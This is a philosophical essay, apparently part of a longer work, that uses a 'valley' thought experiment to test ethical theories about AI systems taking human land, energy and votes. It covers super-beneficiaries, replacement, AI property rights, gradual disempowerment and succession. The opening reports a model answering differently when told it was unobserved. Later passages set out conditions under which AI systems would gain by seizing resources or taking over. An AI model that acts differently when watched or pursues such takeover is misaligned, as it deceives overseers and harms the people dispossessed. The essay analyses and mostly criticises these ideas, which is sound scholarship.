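Asking the systems themselves doesn't help much. They learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and what they report can depend on who seems to be listening. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13 per cent of the time when questioned normally and 27 per cent when told its answer was private. If its reports about its own actions vary this much, we should be at least as cautious about its reports of its inner life.

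Even with firm evidence that an AI system is conscious, we still wouldn't know how much it gains from a valley, or how many newcomers there are. Anthropic ran many copies of one model during its investigation, and some of them disagreed with the original. If every copy counts as a separate being, the owner of a data centre can turn one newcomer into thousands in an afternoon, but if all the copies count as one, 100 copies farming the valley are a single newcomer.

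If today's systems have no well-being, the gain goes to their owners, their users or the public. Who gets it can determine whether there is a net gain. If well-being rises with wealth as slowly as in the earlier utilitarian illustration, 100 owners who become ten times richer gain about 500 points in total, less than the residents' loss of 600. If the benefits instead reach 4,000 customers who gain a point each, the total gain is 4,000 points, as in the dispersed version of the valley case.

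How widely the benefits spread varies across the measured cases. Google DeepMind released its storm models for anyone to use, so the benefits can reach people in a hurricane's path who have never paid the company anything. In physics, the researcher who asks the question gets the answer, but Chandra and colleagues point out that beginners are losing problems they used to learn from, and worry that poorer institutions won't be able to afford the computing that harder problems need. Software developers produce more, but total use of new apps hasn't changed, so it is hard to say how much anyone else has gained.

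The remaining assumption is that the newcomer is in no greater need than the residents. If AI systems have no well-being, only the needs of the people behind them matter, and the owners of data centres are rarely worse off than their neighbours. If AI systems do have well-being, one that will stop running without more electricity may be in serious need, unlike the newcomers in the valley case, who have somewhere else to live. But its developers decide how many copies to run and how much power each requires, so they could create such a need whenever they liked.

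## What each theory says about AI taking human resources

Suppose AI systems come to meet every assumption, and their lives can go well or badly. Suppose they also want farmland to cover with solar panels, the electricity that now heats homes, and as many votes as their numbers would give them. Much of the reasoning about the valley also applies to these systems, but their case differs from the newcomers' because they can copy themselves, many of the resources they could use are in space, and people decide what kinds of minds to build.

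### Super-beneficiaries and the total

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being from resources than humans do. The simplest is that they may need fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. In a shortage, this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

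Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, so one of them could live through thousands of years in a single calendar year. This increases how much one being could gain, but it doesn't much reduce the computing resources needed for each year of experience. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware.

Their pleasures could be stronger too. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance to reproduce, whereas no single meal matters that much, so natural selection may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. If well-being means getting what you want, they could also build minds that are easy to satisfy, such as one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind would need nothing from the valley except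 enough power to run, but there could be a great many of them.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should then give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. The same reasoning applies to land, energy and political control, since these matter to a utilitarian only as means to well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this, and look for a compromise.

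### Leaving people a small share

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Suppose the value that AI systems produce is proportional to their resources, and would be *V* if they had everything. Leaving humans a share *s* then reduces it to (1 − *s*)*V*. Leaving humans 1 per cent therefore reduces the total by 1 per cent, or slightly less once we count what humans get from their share.

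Humans have much more at stake in that 1 per cent, because extra wealth does less for people who already have plenty. The table is for a future in which resources have grown to a million times today's level and the human population has stayed the same. Each person starts at 10 points, and each doubling of what a person has adds 1.5, as in the earlier utilitarian illustration.

| Humans' share | Compared with what humans have today | Each person's well-being | Value AI systems forgo |
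|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Humanity dies out | None |
| 0.01% | 100 times as much | About 20 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 times as much | About 30 | 1% |
| Everything | A million times as much | About 40 | 100% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary people might find the 0.01 per cent share at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything. In the table it is only half as good, so their figure requires the benefits of wealth to level off faster than the table assumes. Even on the table's figures, the share doubles everyone's well-being and reduces the AI systems' total by one ten-thousandth.

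An AI system that cares mainly about the total could therefore have good reasons to leave people something. If it isn't certain that utilitarianism is true, it can hedge by giving up only 1 per cent of the resources. It may also want to avoid a war. If fighting carried a 2 per cent chance of destroying everything, the expected loss would be twice as large as the humans' share. And if its resources double every year, starting with 99 per cent of them instead of all of them would put it only about five days behind.

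A strict maximizer with none of these reasons still takes the rest. In the valley, suppose the newcomers could leave one of the 100 residents on her plot and lose only 1 per cent of their gain. They would lose 40 points and she would avoid losing 6, so the total is still higher if they evict her, just as it was higher if they evicted everybody. If the total gain equals ten billion good lives, 1 per cent of it is a hundred million good lives, and a utilitarian can't ignore those just because the other 99 per cent is larger.

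The small-share argument also protects an amount of resources rather than a particular place, so super-beneficiaries could honour it by moving the residents to a richer valley against their will. If a hundred groups each ask for 1 per cent, granting every request would leave nothing for the super-beneficiaries.

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the compromise going once one side could overpower the other. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the compromise and would design other minds to want the same.

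### Shiller's case for replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should let humanity come to an end. He assumes we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally important way but lack our cruelty, our unfulfillable desires and our ageing bodies. He also relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist.

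To defend the principle, he points out that most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though the people who suffer from it may exist only because of our choice. He finds it hard to accept this while denying that we should make future lives much better when we can. Since artificial creatures could do more with the same land, energy and raw materials, he concludes that they should take the place of human descendants.

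This is close to the better-use principle, except that Shiller rules out forcing the change on people who don't want it. Nobody would have to die early, and each human generation could be smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do this, and allows that people may have a right to human children. Residents of the valley who took his advice would stay for the rest of their lives and leave the land to the newcomers, but his argument wouldn't permit anyone to remove residents who ignored it.

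Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) replies that humans were improving their lives by artificial means long before AI, since language and writing are artificial too. This is a fair reminder that people can change without being replaced, but people who learned to write didn't stop having children. Shiller argues against perfecting human beings instead, because our bodies are hard to repair and even perfect humans would need a lot of land to feed them.

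The small-share argument is a better reply. If keeping humanity would reduce what AI systems could achieve by 1 per cent or less, concern for future generations gives us little reason to disappear. Shiller partly concedes this when he says that we could keep small human communities for the sake of diversity. His principle also applies only if we would lose comparatively little. Many people would consider the end of their families and traditions an enormous loss, even if the last generation lived comfortably.

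### Human holdings and unclaimed space

If people's ability to lead their own lives is the basis for a side constraint on how others may treat them, an AI system may not seize a farm for its solar panels, however happy the electricity would make the system. If the system can lead a life of its own, the constraint also limits what people may do to it.

But people don't own many of the things they depend on. Most households don't own the electricity they will use next winter. If AI systems outbid them for it, nobody has violated their rights, even though their houses will be as cold as if it had been stolen.

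Shulman and Bostrom find a similar problem with public money. Suppose a government can pay out 1,000,000 a day and has 10,000 human citizens, who each need 50 a day to live. If 990,000 digital minds become entitled to the same payment, each human and each digital mind gets 1 a day. That might keep a digital mind running, but the humans would starve. If the government instead spends the money where it buys the most life, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

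The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about boundaries in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a 2024 series of essays. The title of one essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, refers to an imaginary AI that would turn everything, including us, into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that Clippy's odd taste is only part of what is wrong with it, because it also leaves no room for others who want different things. Decent people do leave that room, which lets them live together without agreeing about what is valuable. In another essay, *An even deeper atheism*, he asks whether the usual reasons for fearing an AI with slightly different values also apply to other human beings. If they do, we need boundaries against powerful people as well as machines.

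Most of the universe has no such boundaries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from claiming territory in space, and nobody lives on the asteroids. An AI system that mined them would evict no one, so a Lockean could let it keep what it used, as long as it left enough and as good for others. This proviso would be easy to satisfy at first. But systems that copy themselves quickly might claim everything within reach before people had built many ships, and then the proviso would matter as much as it does in the valley. Some uses of space also affect people on Earth. A dense ring of solar collectors closer to the sun could shade a farmer's fields, though collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would take nothing from him.

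Equal shares would give humans limited protection. If every person, human or digital, may claim an equal share of unowned resources, ten billion humans can together claim all of them today, but only about 1 per cent once there are also a trillion digital minds. Preventing this would require a rule on whether copying a mind creates a new claim.

### Comparing objections when beings can copy themselves

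Contractualists face the same difficulty. A single super-beneficiary that would gain 4,000 points from the valley seems to have a far stronger objection to staying out than a resident has to leaving. But if 4,000 digital minds would gain one point each, the case is the dispersed version again, where Scanlon's original view favours the residents.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for treating these cases as the same. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being, but the first path they describe is to make a great many digital minds.

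It may be hard to tell which case we are in. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. The table shows what follows if 4,000 copies would each gain a point.

| How we count the copies | Largest gain to one person | Number of people who can object | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| One person, whose gains add up | 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
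| One person, who has the same experience in 4,000 places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting the copies as one person would keep them from outvoting the residents, but it may leave the residents worse off. Gains within a single life normally add up, so the copies' shared objection would have enormous force. Counting them as separate people becomes more plausible the longer they run, since they will have different experiences and may come to disagree.

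A contractualist can refuse to make room for digital minds that somebody would like to create, because minds that don't exist yet have no objections. If the residents keep the valley and nobody builds a data centre there, no digital mind has missed out on its life. Once digital minds exist, however, their objections could be very strong. Developers often replace old software with new versions, so, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, digital minds could have very short lives even though they would be able to live long ones. A digital mind's objection to being deleted is hardly weaker than a person's objection to turning off the air conditioning.

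But developers could create such claims whenever they liked. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people producing a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

We could apply the same rules to digital minds without discriminating against them, and it is hard to see who could reasonably reject those rules. Whoever makes a mind pays for its upkeep, so the mind gets its electricity and the neighbours keep theirs. Without a similar rule for votes, one AI system could outvote the valley's 100 residents by making 100 copies of itself.

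### Trade between humans and AI systems

As long as people can switch AI systems off, contractarianism gives those systems fairly weak claims. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a contractarian theory might entitle humans to a large share if humans had great power over digital minds, but they find such theories "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. The same reasoning would favour AI systems if they became more powerful than humans.

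In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein look for terms that both people and AI systems could keep. They worry that if the two had different goals, each would have reason to strike first, people by switching the systems off and the systems by preventing people from doing so. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then trade, and each would lose the benefits of that trade by fighting.

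| What happens | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one side attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Trade makes keeping the peace the better choice for each side if it expects the other to do the same. Either side could still start a war if it feared the other would attack.

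*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also presents a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and bring claims against humans. But it warns that some rights could make a gradual or sudden takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property and contract rights can give an AI system a reason not to seize the valley, but they also let it save up and buy it.

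Trade can benefit both sides even when their abilities differ greatly. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or make 100 chairs, while a person can write one report or make one chair. The system gives up ten reports for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells the system a chair for five reports, both gain. Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and it can seem to guarantee that human work will always be worth something.

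The person's work may not be worth enough for her to live on. The example assumes that the system's only alternative is to do without her help. If it could use her land and energy to run more systems like itself, it would have to compare her chairs with everything those systems would make. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Shulman and Bostrom describe how copying digital minds could drive wages down towards the cost of running one, which may be less than a human needs to survive.

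On a theory based only on mutual advantage, peace lasts while

*t* + *c* > *r*,

where *t* is what AI systems gain from trading with people, *c* is what it would cost them to seize our resources, and *r* is what those resources are worth to them. If *t* is 10, *c* is 5 and *r* is 12, they do better to trade. If *t* and *c* both fall to 1, they do better to take everything, although people have done nothing to deserve it. People who can't earn wages might live on rent, but a landlord needs tenants who respect his title.

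### Deciding what the newcomers want

The valley's residents had no say in what kind of newcomers arrived, but people make AI systems and can try to make ones that respect human property even when the systems gain nothing by it. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be a defensible compromise. They compare it to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, and their examples are the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

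It can still seem wrong to manufacture the consent of those who will lose out. Most people would be uneasy if parents edited their children's genes so that the children would gladly hand over their wages. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, while anyone who builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences. An engineered child might also have buried desires that conflict with the engineered ones, a conflict that a digital mind's designers could perhaps avoid.

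These differences are real, but someone could also use them to defend building a mind that enjoys working itself to exhaustion. Building AI systems to have a modest respect for other people's property is much easier to defend, since we ask that of everybody. If we built in more and more privileges for ourselves, we would start to look like the colonizers, and the AI systems like a people whose wishes we had chosen for our own convenience.

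People may also want AI systems to outlive them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because humanlike lives would continue after our deaths. Parents often hope that their children will surpass them and leave them the house, but they don't usually have to give it up while they are still alive.

### Giving up control without a seizure

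AI systems might end up with most of humanity's resources without taking any by force. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve those interests. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever rebelled.

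In the valley, each resident might have a good reason to sell. Suppose the newcomers pay each seller enough to leave her 2 points better off, but each sale leaves every other resident 0.05 points worse off, because the school shrinks and the community has less political influence. The first seller goes from 10 points to 12. If all 100 residents sell, each gains 2 points and loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, ending at about 7. Nobody forced them to sell, and each did better by selling no matter how many of her neighbours sold.

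A defender of side constraints has little to object to here if nobody lied. A utilitarian would weigh the residents' total loss of 295 against the newcomers' much larger gain. A contractarian could advise the residents to make a binding agreement to sell only as a group, because this would benefit them all. A contractualist could ask whether people can reasonably reject a principle that lets their neighbours' sales destroy the community around them. None of these replies depends on how strong or well armed the newcomers are.

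If 51 of the valley's 100 residents vote to let AI systems run it, the other 49 haven't agreed, and neither have the residents' grandchildren. Most laws also bind people who didn't agree to them, but people can usually repeal them. If the residents hand over power permanently, later generations lose that option.

Colonizers also gained land by buying it and by making people dependent on them. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at the government's trading houses. He expected people who couldn't pay to become willing to give up land. So the colonial comparison can still apply when nobody uses force. We need to know whether the sellers understood what they were giving up and whether they could have lived tolerably if they had refused. People who had relied on AI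 for a generation might find it hard to answer either question without asking an AI system.

### The argument over succession

Some people would welcome a transfer of power to AI, or at least advise us to think well of it. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, gave a four-step argument that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He said that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

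Even if he is right about all of this, he has only described what will happen. Like Monroe, he would need a moral premise to show that it ought to happen. Sutton is more persuasive about the attitude we should take. He points out that most people already have little influence over their governments, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make change less frightening. He warns against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first", and thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go the way you want. Patel replied that feeling kinship with our successors wouldn't make them safe to trust, since the Nazis were human too.

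The residents do rely on having been there first, but they claim only a valley. Someone can agree with Sutton that humans have no right to direct the universe forever and still think people may keep their homes. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, so he shouldn't accept dispossession.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella goes further and wants us to aim for a *worthy successor*. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he defines this as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a result, moral value. A defender could say that we are glad earlier species could not halt evolution at their own stage, so we should hesitate to halt it at ours. The weak step is the inference from greater capability to greater moral value, which is as hard to establish here as it was for Nozick's visitors.

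Some of Faggella's guests set different conditions. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees says whether humans should step aside depends on whether the AIs are conscious. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith hopes for a wiser civilization that uses AI, and such a civilization could still include people.

*Alignment and succession*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes the claim that humans shouldn't steer the future from the claim that a universe containing only AI experiences could be better than ours. To show what is wrong with such views, it imagines someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever we like about the forest. We like countless things about a forest, and any list would leave some out. Choosing a single word for what matters, such as "complexity", doesn't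 solve the problem either, because one standard measure of complexity is highest for random noise.

A reader answered that a better forest needn't be plastic, and described one with redwood-sized trees, plenty of peaches and no mosquitoes. The plastic forest comparison is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have written down everything valuable, but it doesn't rule out a successor better than us.

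*Alignment and succession* also recommends "a certain territoriality", meaning that people may defend their part of the universe without first proving that this is optimal. The same reader asked why AI systems shouldn't also be territorial and claim everything. Williams's appeal to loyalty had a similar weakness.

Kulveit, in *The memetics of AI successionism*, asks why the idea spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacing humanity is a noble step in cosmic history lets them see themselves as heroes. This could explain why some people find the idea attractive, but a comforting belief may still be true, and one reader noted that belief in AI's dangers could be explained similarly. Kulveit objects more directly that advocates tend to avoid asking who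 has the right to decide and what should happen if people now alive don't agree.

Other critics want an alternative ideal. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that utilitarian logic implies we should replace ourselves with minds that are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. It proposes instead integrating new minds into human society, and restricting their autonomy until they are integrated. But closeness to our society may not favour humans for long, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, we may have closer social ties to AI advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

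Advocates can answer Kulveit that keeping humans in charge is also a decision on behalf of others. If AI systems can suffer, people who keep power over them might cause suffering on an enormous scale, and the systems haven't agreed to that. This is a strong reason to give such systems legal protection and perhaps a share in government, but a much weaker reason to let a few companies build humanity's replacement before anyone else has agreed. If the companies did so, the newcomers might reach the valley having done nothing wrong, and the residents' complaint would be against the people who made them.
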